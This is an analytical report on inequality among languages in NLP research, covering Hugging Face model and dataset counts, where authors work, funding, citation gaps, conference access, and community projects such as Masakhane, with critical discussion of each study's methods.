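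A better argument is that English has pulled further away from the line since large language models became popular. If so, its share of models has probably grown, but many of those models are minor variants of others. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face are related in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants. Of the 18 that developers made directly from it, 13 were quantized copies, which store the same model with less precise numbers so that it runs on cheaper hardware.

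Such variants probably inflate the count for English more than for other languages. Laufer and colleagues found that original models often list many languages, while versions adapted from them tend to list only a few and shift towards English. Of the models that listed any language, more than 75 percent listed English and 4.4 percent listed Chinese, the second most common.

Most uploaded models also get little use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) excluded every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models but only 2.4 percent of the downloads. Many of the 50,000 new English models may therefore have had hardly any users beyond their developers.

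The adaptations still show where developers put their effort, so the drift towards English is evidence of concentration, but it is a poor measure of how much worse off speakers of other languages have become. Occhini and colleagues call English "overresourced", because another English model adds little to what English speakers already have. They also acknowledge that their counts do not measure quality. The gap in quality can narrow while the gap in counts widens, as has happened in sorting Swahili texts by topic.

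The labels are another source of error, because developers usually choose them and Hugging Face does not enforce a standard form. *An Analysis of Multilingual Models on Hugging Face* had to merge labels such as "en", "eng" and "English" before counting the languages of 373,116 models.

Occhini and colleagues defend their choice of Hugging Face by comparing it with the ACL Anthology. They matched 18,183 papers to 328 languages and compared the distribution of papers from 2004 to 2020 with that of Hugging Face models in 2020. The comparison suggests that the site was a reasonable guide to the field in 2020, before most of the growth, but it cannot show whether papers have since become more concentrated on a few languages. Papers seem to have become less concentrated in the 2010s, judging by the rise in entropy that Joshi and colleagues found at several conferences.

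### Shares in other counts

Other counts suggest that shares have changed little, at least for datasets. Ranathunga and de Silva counted the datasets on Hugging Face twice, eight months apart, and separated large languages with institutional support from the rest:

| | November 2021 | July 2022 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large institutional languages | 3,529 | 4,140 | 17% |
| All other languages | 455 | 600 | 32% |
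| Share of large institutional languages | 88.6% | 87.3% | – |

They described this as the rich getting richer. The large languages gained 611 datasets while all the others together gained 145, so the gap in the number of datasets widened. But the others grew at a faster rate, and their share of the total rose slightly. These figures cover only eight months, which is too short to establish a trend.

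Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) audited 3,916 datasets for *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, which provides the longest record of the trend. The number of languages in the text and speech datasets rose to more than 600 by 2024, with jumps in 2019 and 2023 when a few huge multilingual collections appeared. But the Gini coefficients for individual languages, which measure how unevenly the data is spread among them, did not change significantly after 2013. Text became more evenly spread across language families, but speech did not. Most new datasets still covered only one language, which limited the effect of the big collections.

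This is the best evidence that shares have been steady, but it would not show a recent change. The coefficients are cumulative, so the 2024 value includes every earlier dataset, and a few years of improvement would barely change it. A finding of "not significantly changed" also doesn't rule out a modest shift.

Downloads give a more recent picture. Wilson and colleagues compared all downloads of datasets from Hugging Face with those in November 2025 alone:

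| Datasets | All downloads | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 79% | 68% |
| Several languages including English | 12% | 20% |
| No English | 9% | 12% |

The share of English-only datasets was 11 percentage points lower in November, but most of the difference went to multilingual datasets that include English. The share of datasets without any English rose by only three points, and a single month may not be typical.

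Model counts also provide some evidence against a widening gap. AI World's *The growing number of non-English Models* (2025) reports that Ukrainian, Swedish, Arabic, Turkish and Chinese had the fastest growth on Hugging Face between 2024 and 2025. A language that grows faster than English gains on it in relative terms, even if the absolute difference increases. But all five are official languages with schools and mass media, and their gains don't help languages that rank below Maithili.

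For some neglected languages, the creation of new datasets may even have slowed. Tan and Duan dated the datasets they found for languages that the catalogues largely miss. The number of new datasets peaked around 2020 and then appeared to decline modestly until 2025. Part of the decline may not be real, because researchers have had less time to cite recent datasets. But even a steady number would be a falling share of the total, since the monthly number of new datasets on Hugging Face has risen more than tenfold since March 2022. This comparison is rough, because many of those uploads are not language data.

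Results differ even within a narrow field. Tonneau and colleagues found in 2024 that English was becoming less dominant among datasets for detecting hate speech. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) found no such decline and suggests that the results may differ because the two studies searched in different ways and places.

### Where new technology would be feasible

Occhini and colleagues also built an index, EQUATE, to identify languages for which developers could do more with what already exists. It combines 29 features of each language, covering AI resources such as text and models, digital infrastructure such as internet access, and social and economic conditions such as education. The score is based on a geometric mean, which multiplies the parts instead of adding them, so a very low value in one area sharply lowers the score.

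The index identifies 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that have fewer than three models or other technologies despite a reasonable basis for developing them, such as web text, a Bible translation or a good description of the grammar. It also highlights Moroccan Arabic, which has little digital text but is spoken in a country with adequate infrastructure. Developers have tended to work on standard Arabic instead.

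The scores are less precise than they look. Occhini and colleagues used a single central point to assign each language to a region, then applied figures for that region or the whole country. A minority poorer than its neighbours will therefore seem readier than it is. Where a country had no figure, they used one from a country at a similar level of development.

In two surveys, 28 and 20 experts ranked the features to determine their weights. Only three experts in each survey worked in Africa or South Asia.

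EQUATE measures only whether a technology is feasible. Occhini and colleagues argue that only direct work with speakers can establish whether anyone wants it, so a high score justifies approaching a community but not yet building the technology.

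## Who writes, funds and cites the research

Few authors of NLP papers work in Africa or South Asia, and few of the experts who helped weight EQUATE did. Representation is the share of authors, funders, reviewers and cited work that comes from a region or from a language's speakers. It differs from research attention, because a team in Pittsburgh can publish on Yoruba.

Most counts measure representation by where authors work, because papers list each author's institution but not their nationality or native language. A Nigerian Yoruba speaker at a German university therefore counts as German, and a Canadian at a company in Nairobi counts as Kenyan. *The Rise of AfricaNLP*, a survey of African research, has a first author who lists institutions in Mexico and the United States, while several of its other authors work in Ethiopia, Nigeria and South Africa. A count of first authors' workplaces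 would record no African contribution to the paper.

Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, prefers to classify researchers by workplace rather than by nationality or birthplace, partly because workplace is easier to find and partly because a university's location affects which projects and funds are available. Workplace is therefore a good measure of where the jobs and budgets are, but it probably understates how many researchers speak a little-studied language, because many people from the Global South move abroad to study or work.

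### Where authors work

*A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) reports that papers at five major conferences in 2018 listed 2,695 affiliations. Of these, 1,114 (41.3 percent) were in North America and 5 (0.2 percent) were in Africa.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the ACL conference, grouped Africa with Europe and the Middle East in its statistics, so they gave no separate figure for Africa. That combined region supplied 19 percent of conference attendees in 2017. The Americas, also counted as one region, supplied 55 percent of attendees and 74 percent of the association's fellows, who are mostly senior researchers.

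*Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (Rungta, Singh and colleagues, 2022) covered a much longer period, using about 70,000 ACL Anthology papers published up to January 2022. A program looked for countries and universities in the heading of each paper. Authors in North America and Western Europe wrote 65 percent of the papers. Those in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia together wrote 3.7 percent, although nearly a third of the world's people live there. These regions include Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil, which have 710, 524 and 228 languages.

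The program found no country for 14,818 papers, about 21 percent of the total. When the researchers labelled 1,000 papers by hand, the program's answer exactly matched theirs for 84.5 percent. They attribute the errors to page layouts that differ by venue, not by country. If so, the errors would hardly change a gap this wide. Like other counts based on the Anthology, this one misses most papers from national conferences and regional journals.

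The geography has changed a great deal since then. Joanne (2025), in *ACL 2025 Opens Amid a Deepening Shift in Global NLP Research Participation*, a forum post written as the conference opened, gives these shares of first authors:

| Country | ACL 2024 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 30.5% | 51.3% |
| United States | 29.5% | 14.0% |
| India | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Germany | 3.4% | 2.8% |

The post does not explain how authors' countries were determined, and a jump of 21 points in one year may partly reflect a change in method. Of the roughly 20,000 authors in 2025, 51.0 percent were in China and 18.6 percent in the United States. The 12 countries named in the post together had 90 percent of the authors. None of them is in Africa or Latin America, and India, with 2.3 percent, is the only one in South Asia.

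### China's growth and the range of languages

This shift seems not to have greatly reduced the share of papers on English, as it should have if researchers mostly studied their own languages. Barkhordar and colleagues counted recent papers, including those from ACL 2025, and found that 78 percent dealt only with English and about 2 percent only with Chinese.

If both sets of figures applied to the same 100 papers, about 51 would have a first author in China, and 22 would involve some language other than English or no clear language. Even if authors in China had written all 22, their other 29 papers, or 57 percent of their output, would be on English alone. The real share is probably higher, since authors elsewhere also write about other languages. This calculation is only rough because the two sets of papers differ, and most of those that Barkhordar and colleagues counted came from EMNLP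 between 2023 and 2025.

China's growth has added research on Chinese, which was already the second most studied language in most counts. Authors in China also led most of the papers on Tibetan that Cao and colleagues surveyed, but there is little sign that the growth has led to research on many other languages. Field and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that research leaned heavily towards European languages, even though researchers in Asia were a substantial part of the research community.

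This is likely because researchers in Beijing and Boston compete for places at the same conferences and use the same English benchmarks. A change in where researchers work has little effect on which languages they study if the criteria for publication stay the same. Researchers at African institutions face the same incentives, but many have turned to African languages anyway.

### Who writes about African languages

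*The Rise of AfricaNLP* found 21 papers on African languages from 2006 and 287 from 2024, with a sharp rise after 2019. It attributes the rise to community groups such as Masakhane and to pretrained models, which let researchers work with less data. Both arrived at about the same time, so the counts cannot separate their effects. The counts also don't show that African languages make up a larger share of NLP research, because the whole field has grown fast. Submissions to ACL, for example, increased tenfold in ten years, according to Joanne.

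The survey identified the authors' institutions for 1,367 of its 1,902 papers. It concludes that most of the leading institutions are outside Africa. This is true of the full list, but five of the eight institutions with the most papers were African: the universities of Pretoria, Stellenbosch, Cape Town and Addis Ababa, and the Masakhane network. Pretoria came first with 53 papers, followed by Carnegie Mellon University in the United States with 44 and Saarland University in Germany with 38.

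Three of those five are South African universities. No Nigerian institution is in the top eight, although Nigeria has far more people than South Africa and is home to most speakers of Yoruba and Igbo. The list understates one Nigerian university's paper count by entering it twice, as "Bayero University" with 12 papers and "Bayero University Kano" with 8, but the combined total is at most 20, still well below Pretoria's.

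African institutions made up 0.2 percent of affiliations at the 2018 conferences, but they are far more prominent in research on African languages. More research jobs in Pretoria or Addis Ababa would probably produce more papers on those languages, though new jobs in China have mostly led to more papers on English.

### Who pays

Funding for this research comes mainly from outside Africa. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* found supporters named in the acknowledgements of 412 papers. The US National Science Foundation appeared in 52, Google in 47 and South Africa's National Research Foundation in 42, plus 3 more under a slightly different name. The Lacuna Fund, which was set up by the Rockefeller Foundation, Google's charitable arm and a Canadian government research centre, appeared in 25, followed by OpenAI with 21 and the European Union with 19.

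South Africa's foundation is the only African body among the ten most frequent funders. Two papers list Nigeria's federal government as a funder. This difference may help explain why several South African languages get more research than their numbers of speakers would suggest.

These are counts of papers, so a five-year grant and a few hundred dollars of free access to a model each count once per paper. Free access may explain much of OpenAI's high position. The other 1,490 papers named no supporter, but some of their authors had university or government salaries that they did not acknowledge. Public salaries in Africa could therefore be paying for much more of the research than the list shows.

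Funders can influence which languages researchers choose. Two US agencies for intelligence and defence research each supported nine of the papers. Their reasons for wanting a Somali translation system may differ from those of a health ministry in Mogadishu, though the data may be equally useful to both. The work could stop if the funder loses interest, and a language whose only funder is abroad has nobody to take over.

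Support has at least become broader, with the number of organisations thanked in papers rising from 26 in 2016 to 165 in 2024. The number of papers also rose, so the average project was not necessarily better funded.

Some of the help was computing power, which can be hard to get without a well-equipped university. The University of British Columbia's computing service and Canada's national research computing organisation each appear in 11 papers, and the chipmaker Nvidia appears in 10. A researcher in Accra would probably need a Canadian co-author to use either Canadian service. That gives the Canadian partner some say over the project, even if the idea and the data came from Ghana.

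### Who gets cited

Citations affect careers and grants, so a region can publish more and still have little influence. Rungta and colleagues linked each paper in the ACL Anthology to the Anthology papers it cited, then calculated the average number of citations per paper for each country. They limited most of the analysis to the ten countries with the most papers, which include China and India but no country in Africa or Latin America.

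The difference in average citations between the most and least cited of these ten countries grew from 6.3 in 2000 to 15.1 in 2021. Like English's lead in number of models, this is an absolute gap, and it can grow simply because papers from every country collect more citations as the field expands. Averages also depend heavily on a few famous papers. The median paper from the United States had 6 citations in 2021, and the median paper from India had 3. That gap is much smaller, though the US figure is still twice India's.

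Part of the gap could arise because some countries publish more in workshops, whose papers are cited less than those at ACL or EMNLP. Rungta and colleagues therefore compared the median number of citations for each country's papers with the median for all papers at the same venue, across 13 venues. The United States was above the overall median in all 13, the United Kingdom in 10 and Germany in 6. Japan was below it in 12, and China and India were below it in all 13.

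They made a similar comparison by subject, using common pairs of words in titles to identify subjects. In sentiment analysis, for example, the 82 papers from the United States had a median of 7 citations, and the 65 from China had a median of 4. In relation extraction (finding stated connections between people, places and things in text), the medians were 10 for the United States and 6 for China. Choosing unpopular subjects or less prestigious venues therefore does not explain the whole gap.

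The age of the papers might explain more of the citation gap. By 2021, an ACL paper from 2010 had had 11 years to collect citations, while one from 2020 had had one year. If most of China's papers at a venue were recent, their median would be low even if researchers cited them as often as American papers of the same age. Neither the comparison by venue nor the one by subject adjusts for the papers' age.

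A separate analysis compares papers of the same age. In the first year or two after publication, the most cited of the ten countries had about 3.5 more citations per paper than the least cited, and after 15 years it had about 23 more. So age does not fully explain the gap either. But this analysis combines all venues, and its 15-year figure includes only papers from 2006 or earlier. Comparing papers from the same venue and year would be much more convincing than either analysis.

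The language studied is another possible cause. A paper on Hindi may get few citations because few people work on Hindi, wherever its authors live. The citation analysis by Blasi and colleagues cannot settle this, because they considered only how many languages each paper covered.

Rungta and colleagues also found that researchers in all ten countries they examined cited papers from their own country most, and that they cited papers from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Canada heavily. The habit of citing compatriots puts small research communities at a disadvantage even if nobody is prejudiced against them. An author in Senegal has few compatriots in the field who might cite the work, while an American author has thousands.

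On average, the ten countries gave 71 percent of their citations to one another. The researchers describe the other 29 percent as going to the rest of the world, but some of those citations may be to papers for which the program found no country. The share going to Africa or Latin America must be much smaller than 29 percent.

The ten countries did spread their citations more evenly over time. The Gini coefficient, which measures this inequality, fell from 0.60 in 2000 to 0.39 in 2021. Papers from outside the leading countries therefore received a more equal share of citations, even as the difference in average citations grew.

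For joint papers, the coefficient rose instead, from 0.37 to 0.53 for Africa and from 0.41 to 0.61 for South America. It measures only how evenly a region spreads its joint papers over other regions, so the rise does not establish the decreased collaboration that Rungta and colleagues describe. African researchers could be writing many more joint papers than in 2000, mostly with partners in one or two regions. The number of joint papers was still low in 2021, and researchers on both continents worked more with colleagues in Europe and Asia than with those in North America.

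### Which topics under-represented researchers work on

Tint argues that diversity in NLP is concentrated in research on fairness, with little in the field's core subjects. To test this, Tint chose 12 general topics, such as machine translation and question answering, and three fairness topics (bias, fairness and ethics). For each topic, Tint recorded the gender and workplace of the 50 authors whom the ACL Anthology's search ranked highest.

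| | Fairness topics (150 authors) | Other topics (600 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.7% | 17.8% |
| North America | 48.0% | 40.3% |
| Europe | 39.3% | 33.0% |
| Asia | 10.0% | 26.5% |
| Oceania | 2.0% | 0% |
| Africa | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| South America | 0% | 0% |

Women's share was almost twice as high in the fairness topics, which supports the argument. The geographic result mostly doesn't, since North America and Europe had 87 percent of the leading authors on fairness and 73 percent on the other topics. Tint accepts that fairness research is less diverse geographically by this measure, but points out that it includes more continents. The African part of that comparison rests on two people, one listed under "bias" and the other under "speech recognition".

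The choice of topics also matters, because none of the 15 was research on low-resource languages or multilingual methods, where much of the work on African languages is done. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* put 896 of its papers under low-resource processing, 638 under multilingual research and only 36 under ethics, bias and fairness. A paper could have several labels, and not all the authors work in Africa. Still, researchers on African languages seem to work mostly in a different specialty from the one Tint examined.

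One of Tint's explanations may apply to them. Researchers who want to work on their own language often find that it has no dataset for question answering or summarisation. They have to build one first, and may spend years producing resources while researchers who work on English can skip that stage and publish new methods.

### Journals, fees and visas

Universities in many African countries reward articles in indexed journals more than conference papers, according to *The Rise of AfricaNLP*. Researchers in Sri Lanka have complained of the same preference. Conferences matter more than journals in NLP, so a lecturer in Kano may have to choose between a paper that counts towards promotion and one that other NLP researchers will read. The AfricaNLP survey gives no figures for how often this happens, but it warns that its search probably missed papers as a result. It proposes that universities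 treat papers at leading conferences as equal to journal articles, and that authors be given a way to publish longer versions in indexed journals.

Presenting at a conference is also expensive. In ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025), the diversity organisers say that registration can cost 2 to 10 times the minimum wage in many parts of the world. They had $24,000 for subsidies, $20,000 from the association and $4,000 from Apple, and received 334 applications. They awarded 12 full or partial travel grants, 12 free in-person registrations and 18 smaller forms of help, such as free membership. Even if every award went to a different person, about seven in eight applicants got nothing from this fund, though some may have attended free as student volunteers.

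Attending online costs less but can still be too expensive. The association received 46 applications for cheaper online registration and gave help mostly to people in Mexico, South America and lower-income countries in Asia and the Middle East. Three of the 12 people who were offered a partial discount turned it down because they could not afford the rest of the fee.

The 2026 ACL conference in San Diego had room for 3,500 people a day, while more than 5,000 had attended in Vienna the year before. The organisers gave the first places to one presenting author per paper and to sponsors and their staff (ACL, 2026). Main conference authors had to register by 11 May, but the organisers planned to announce grants by 26 May. Applicants who were refused a grant had to pay the full fee or cancel and lose part of it.

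A paper could qualify for free or reduced online registration if all its authors were in eligible regions. A paper by a student in Malawi and a co-author in Germany would not qualify. The co-author's university might well pay the fee, but the student would again depend on a partner in a richer country.

Visas seem to have been a smaller obstacle in Vienna than researchers often suggest. ACL's *Visa Chair Handbook* estimates from a survey of applicants that about 90 percent got their visas in time. But the organisers had persuaded the Austrian foreign ministry to speed up applications, which conferences cannot usually count on. The estimate also leaves out people who never applied because they expected a refusal or could not pay for the trip.

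San Diego was probably harder to reach. ACL's *Conference Venue* page warned that a US visa could take one to four months, usually required an interview and cost about $185, with no refund if the application was refused. To give people more time, ACL let authors submit early and receive an invitation letter before their paper was accepted.

Holding a conference in Africa can help African researchers attend more than any visa support letter. EACL, one of the field's main conferences, met in Rabat, Morocco, in March 2026, alongside the AfricaNLP workshop. Many African researchers still had to fly there, and some needed a visa.

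### Reviewers

Some reviewers object that a method tested on a single language other than English might not work in others. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the field's main conferences, advises reviewers against this objection because it applies equally to papers tested only on English. Comments that Barkhordar and colleagues found in reviews from 2023 to 2025 suggest that some reviewers still raise it. Without a similar count from before the advice, it is impossible to tell whether the objection has become less common.

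Changing who reviews might do more. The system's editors write in ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* that all qualified authors of a submitted paper have had to review since May 2025. Reviewers should therefore come to resemble authors more closely, and many more of them will work in China. But a reviewer in Shanghai who publishes only on English may be as doubtful about a paper on Igbo as one in Seattle. The rule will also add few reviewers from Africa or Latin America as long as few authors work there.

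## What speakers' communities do and control

Speakers can take part in research on their language without becoming authors or reviewers. Someone who records sentences for a Yoruba speech dataset is already taking part, though usually with little control over what happens to the recordings. Participation has five main degrees:

| Role of speakers | What they do | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Write or say something that researchers collect | Often nothing, and they may not know about the research |
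| Annotator | Translate, label or correct data, for pay or as volunteers | How to carry out a task that others designed |
| Co-author | Help with the analysis or writing and get credit | Part of the method and the conclusions |
| Setter of questions | Choose the language, the task and the purpose | What the project is about |
| Owner | Control access to the data or the model | Who may use it, for what and at what price |

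A project can include some of these roles without the others. A paper can list annotators as authors although they had no say in its plan, and a community can own a dataset that outsiders designed. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar scale, which runs from crowdsourcing, where people only supply data, to "extreme citizen science", where they also define the problem and interpret the results. The scale leaves out ownership, which has since become a major point of dispute.

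### Masakhane

In 2019, African researchers founded Masakhane, a network for translation research on African languages, at the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine-learning school. In an early paper, *Masakhane* (2020), the members listed themselves in random order after the symbol ∀ ("for all"), which stood for the whole community.

The organisers recruited through the school, meetups and universities, and later through Twitter, conference workshops and the press. They asked for no qualifications, because relatively few people in sub-Saharan Africa get to university. Within about a year, more than 400 people from at least 20 countries had joined. Members met in weekly video calls, voted on the agenda and published their notes so that anyone who missed a meeting could keep up. Tutorials taught newcomers to train a translation model on Google Colab, a service that provides computing power. Researchers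 from outside Africa could also join, and many became mentors.

Nekoto and colleagues divide translation research into five jobs: writing texts, translating them, selecting and checking the data, building models and judging the results. For English and French, people already do all five, and better systems lead to more translated text, which improves the systems further. For many African languages, some of these jobs go undone, or the people who do them never meet. Masakhane therefore assigned no fixed roles, so a member who joined to get teaching materials translated might end up training a model.

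Some members created data that outsiders probably wouldn't have thought of. A Nigerian team translated its own writing, including undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian member met with Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped a developer get translations that were public in principle but hard to find in internal software. The 2020 paper has nearly 50 authors, including one at that parliament and one at a Nigerian college of dental technology.

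The main product was 46 translation benchmarks, each with a trained model and a test set. The 33 members who made them chose the languages they cared about most. Eleven volunteers then corrected 707 machine translations in nine languages within ten days, often with help from family or friends. The texts were a COVID-19 survey and some TED talks. The BLEU scores in the last two columns below compare the machine's translation with the corrected version, so a perfect score means the volunteer changed nothing.

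| Language | Training sentences | Automatic test | COVID-19 survey | TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.1 | 15.4 | – |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.9 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| Yoruba | 415,100 | 38.6 | 85.9 | 49.2 |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.9 | – | 60.5 |

The automatic test used religious text and made some models look much better than they were on other subjects. A corrected translation resembles the one it started from, which should raise the scores in the last two columns, so the low scores for Nigerian Pidgin and Fon are especially bad.

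Igbo and Yoruba had almost the same amount of training data and similar automatic scores, but their results on the COVID-19 survey differed widely. Nekoto and colleagues suggest that the Igbo training text mixed several dialects, while the volunteer had to choose one. A strict Igbo volunteer or a lenient Yoruba one could also explain part of the difference. In either case, finding the problem required people who read Igbo.

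Most of the benchmarks used JW300, a collection of translated texts from Jehovah's Witnesses. Unless members found other data, they could choose only among languages that Jehovah's Witnesses had already translated texts into. They did not control the text either. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) reports that the public archive OPUS removed JW300 after a legal audit confirmed that the collection violated the source's terms of service.

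Masakhane later moved beyond translation with MasakhaNER, a dataset for finding the names of people, places and organisations in news. The first version covered 10 African languages in 2021, and the second covered 20 in 2022. The second version also showed that English was a poor choice for training models that would then be applied to these languages. Models trained on the best-suited other language scored 14 points higher on average than those trained on English.

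By 2025, members were testing large language models with IrokoBench, and some were asking who profits from African data. Companies can use open datasets as freely as anyone else. Adjovi, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, note that developers have trained models on MasakhaNER and similar community datasets, but that what the models learned is available only through commercial services. They tested ways of prompting such models to produce usable text in Hausa and Fongbe.

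### AmericasNLP and AI4Bharat

AmericasNLP is a series of workshops and shared tasks on Indigenous languages of the Americas. In a shared task, organisers release data and teams compete to build the best system. The 2021 task was to translate from Spanish into ten languages, including Nahuatl, Quechua and Guarani. The organisers, mostly university researchers, choose the languages and the task, and teams need not include anyone who speaks the languages. These tasks attract technical skill to languages that would otherwise get little, but they give speakers less influence than Masakhane's votes did, unless the speakers are among the organisers.

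AI4Bharat is a research laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Indian philanthropists and the government's language-technology programme have paid for much of its work, so it can employ staff and collect data on a scale that volunteers cannot match. For its speech collection IndicVoices, it recorded more than 16,000 people in India's 22 scheduled languages. Most speakers take part by supplying data, and the laboratory and its funders set the research questions.

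The way these groups are organized affects which languages they cover. Dendi, a West African language with about 257,000 speakers, got a Masakhane benchmark because a member wanted one. A larger language could easily have got nothing if no member had taken an interest in it. AI4Bharat covers all of India's scheduled languages, including small ones such as Santali, but Bhojpuri is not on that list, although it has tens of millions of speakers. Volunteers may reach languages that a government overlooks, while a funded laboratory is better placed to give equal attention to every language on its list.

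### The author-language measure

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure whether a language has researchers who concentrate on it. They trained a model that represents each author, language and conference as a list of numbers. From those numbers, the model had to predict words in the titles and abstracts of the associated papers. Authors and languages whose papers use similar words therefore ended up close together. The score for a language takes four steps:

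1. Find the authors closest to the language, for instance the closest ten.
2. For each author, list the 20 closest languages.
3. Give the author 1 if the language comes first on that list, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and so on, or 0 if it is missing.
4. Average the results over the ten authors.

If a language came first for four authors, second for two and fourth for two, and was missing for the other two, its score would be (4 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 10, or 0.55.

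Joshi and colleagues report scores above 0.75 for Japanese, Mandarin, Turkish and Hindi, compared with 0.23 for Javanese, 0.13 for Igbo and 0.02 for Burmese. Each score is an average over the ten authors closest to the language. To score above 0.75, a language must rank first for at least six of them. Burmese must have been missing from at least six authors' lists, because its total before averaging was only about 0.2 and even 20th place adds 0.05. Most of the ten authors closest to Burmese were therefore closer to many other languages.

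However, the measure does not count papers or people. Class 0, whose languages have almost no data, had the highest average of the six classes (0.69), while class 5, which includes English, averaged 0.51. Joshi and colleagues take this to mean that some class 0 languages have small groups devoted to them.

In an extreme case, a language might appear in only one paper, by ten people who have written nothing else. The model's representations of the language and all ten authors would be based on the same title and abstract, so they would probably be very close together. The language could then score 1.00, higher than Japanese, even if the group never publishes again. The scores for class 0 are also unreliable because its languages appear in so few papers.

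A low score is ambiguous too. If most papers that mention Igbo also cover Yoruba, Hausa and 50 other languages, their authors will not be especially close to Igbo, however many papers there are. The measure also doesn't account for whether any of the authors speak the language. It is useful for showing that Burmese had no clear research community in 2020, but less useful for judging how well a language is served.

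### Did Masakhane cause the growth in African research?

There is some evidence that Masakhane changed which languages researchers studied. Its 2020 benchmarks covered translation into roughly 40 languages, of which 16 were in class 0 and 11 in class 1. Research at the main conferences rarely covered such languages. But Masakhane's members had joined because they cared about particular languages, so their choices do not show what an average African researcher would study.

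It is hard to tell whether Masakhane caused the sharp rise in papers on African languages after 2019, because pretrained models and more funding became available at about the same time. The funding included grants from the Lacuna Fund for new datasets.

As evidence of the models' influence, *The Rise of AfricaNLP* notes that "pre-training" occurs 201 times and "transformer" 185 times in the titles and abstracts of the papers it surveyed. These counts confirm that researchers used the new methods, but they might have studied the same languages with older ones.

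The papers' topics followed trends in the wider field. Papers on text generation rose from 14 in 2022 to 40 in 2024, while those on part-of-speech tagging fell from 25 in 2020 to 8 in 2024. New models probably had more influence on which tasks people chose, and community groups on which languages they studied and who did the work. The causes also reinforced each other, since funders could now support an organised network and newcomers could get results with a small dataset.

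Researchers in the Americas had the same pretrained models, so if research on Quechua and Nahuatl grew as fast as research on Yoruba and Igbo, Masakhane would deserve less of the credit for the growth in Africa. A better test would compare African languages that had active Masakhane members with similar ones that did not.

### Languages as data

In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, Bird (2020) criticises outsiders who treat Indigenous languages as data to collect. One example is a speech scientist who asked a linguist only for recordings of a language and their translations. The scientist wanted to test a fully automatic method in which "nothing was known about the language". The linguist already had transcriptions, a dictionary and an inventory of the language's sounds, and there were speakers to ask.

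Researchers describe some languages as "zero-resource." Bird replies that every language has at least a word list and known relatives, and that pretending otherwise excludes the people who know most about the language. Bird also objects to the promise that technology will save endangered languages. There is little evidence that 25 years of recordings have kept people speaking them. Children stop learning a language for social and political reasons that an app does not change. The criticism also applies to Bird's own earlier recording projects.

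The zero-resource setting has a scientific use. Researchers can legitimately use any language to test how much a machine can learn from sound alone, as a child does. Bird's criticism is much stronger when researchers present the same experiment as help for speakers. Bird therefore proposes judging a project by how much of its money goes to Indigenous participants, and whether they receive its products and can maintain them afterwards.

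These standards are demanding, and some researchers may prefer to avoid the subject. Bird argues against giving up but admits the risks are considerable. Members of every community disagree, an outsider can become tied to one clan or gatekeeper, and a project may close after years of work. Marivate also warns of "research paralysis" and recommends making one carefully checked dataset for a local need instead of collecting millions of unchecked words.

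### Do the papers support their promises?

Native speakers can also promise too much in their work. In *Beyond Good Intentions*, Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026) read the abstracts and introductions of 100 papers on multilingual and low-resource NLP and recorded the promises in each paper, the proposed ways of achieving them and the evidence given. Of these papers, 55 percent had a stated goal of serving a community and 48 percent of reducing inequality. They judged that 42 percent commonly relied on weak support, such as anecdotes, unsupported warnings or citations that did not establish the claim.

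A typical paper might describe a language as endangered, introduce a test for finding names in text, and present the test as a step towards saving the language. Even if the language is endangered and the test is good, the paper doesn't show how the test would help save the language. The researchers also compared ten papers on multilingual or low-resource work with ten English or Chinese papers on the same tasks. The English and Chinese papers mostly promised better performance, while the others more often mentioned benefits such as disaster relief or less ethnic tension.

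The percentages may not apply to the field as a whole. Ousidhoum and colleagues started with well-known papers and added others partly by searching for words such as "revival" and "decolonization". This may help explain why 11 percent made unsupported claims about saving languages or decolonising. The researchers also suggest that authors may feel they have to promise social benefits because reviewers expect more justification for work on languages other than English.

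They also question whether large participatory projects lead to research careers. ACL Anthology papers with at least 15 authors rose from 9 in 2020 to 135 in 2025, and they report that first-time authors on these papers almost never publish again. But many of these authors started too recently to have published a second paper, and not every paper with 15 authors comes from a community project. A comparison with first-time authors of smaller papers would be more informative. In Masakhane's first year, more than ten participants went on to publish at workshops, which is encouraging, though they were a small share of its 400 members.

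The criticism is most convincing as advice about evidence. A new Igbo dataset can be worth having even if nobody can show that it reduces inequality. Authors who claim that it does should say who will use it and how. They should also be careful about speaking for all Igbo speakers, since a university lecturer in Lagos may have different needs from a farmer who speaks the same language.

### Too few annotators

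Marivate argues that researchers can now produce models and benchmarks faster than people can check them, and calls this the "annotation scarcity paradox". To judge a chatbot's answer, an evaluator must not only read the language but also notice whether the answer is true, natural, safe and polite. For many languages, few people have both the knowledge and the time to do this, and they often work for little or no pay. Unchecked errors can spread. For example, researchers had to correct the widely used FLORES test for four African languages years after its release.

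There are several ways to stretch the available labour, all with drawbacks:

- Language models can grade the answers, but they are weakest in the languages that most need graders.
- Programs can create variations on existing examples, which may also multiply their mistakes.
- Worldwide campaigns can recruit volunteers. Aya, for example, involved people from over 100 countries and produced instruction data in 65 languages. Volunteers tire, however, and those who live abroad or have good internet access may be over-represented.
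- Researchers can have people check only the most informative test items. If every model answers a question correctly, it does not help to rank them, so annotators can skip it. But finding the informative items requires some annotations to begin with.

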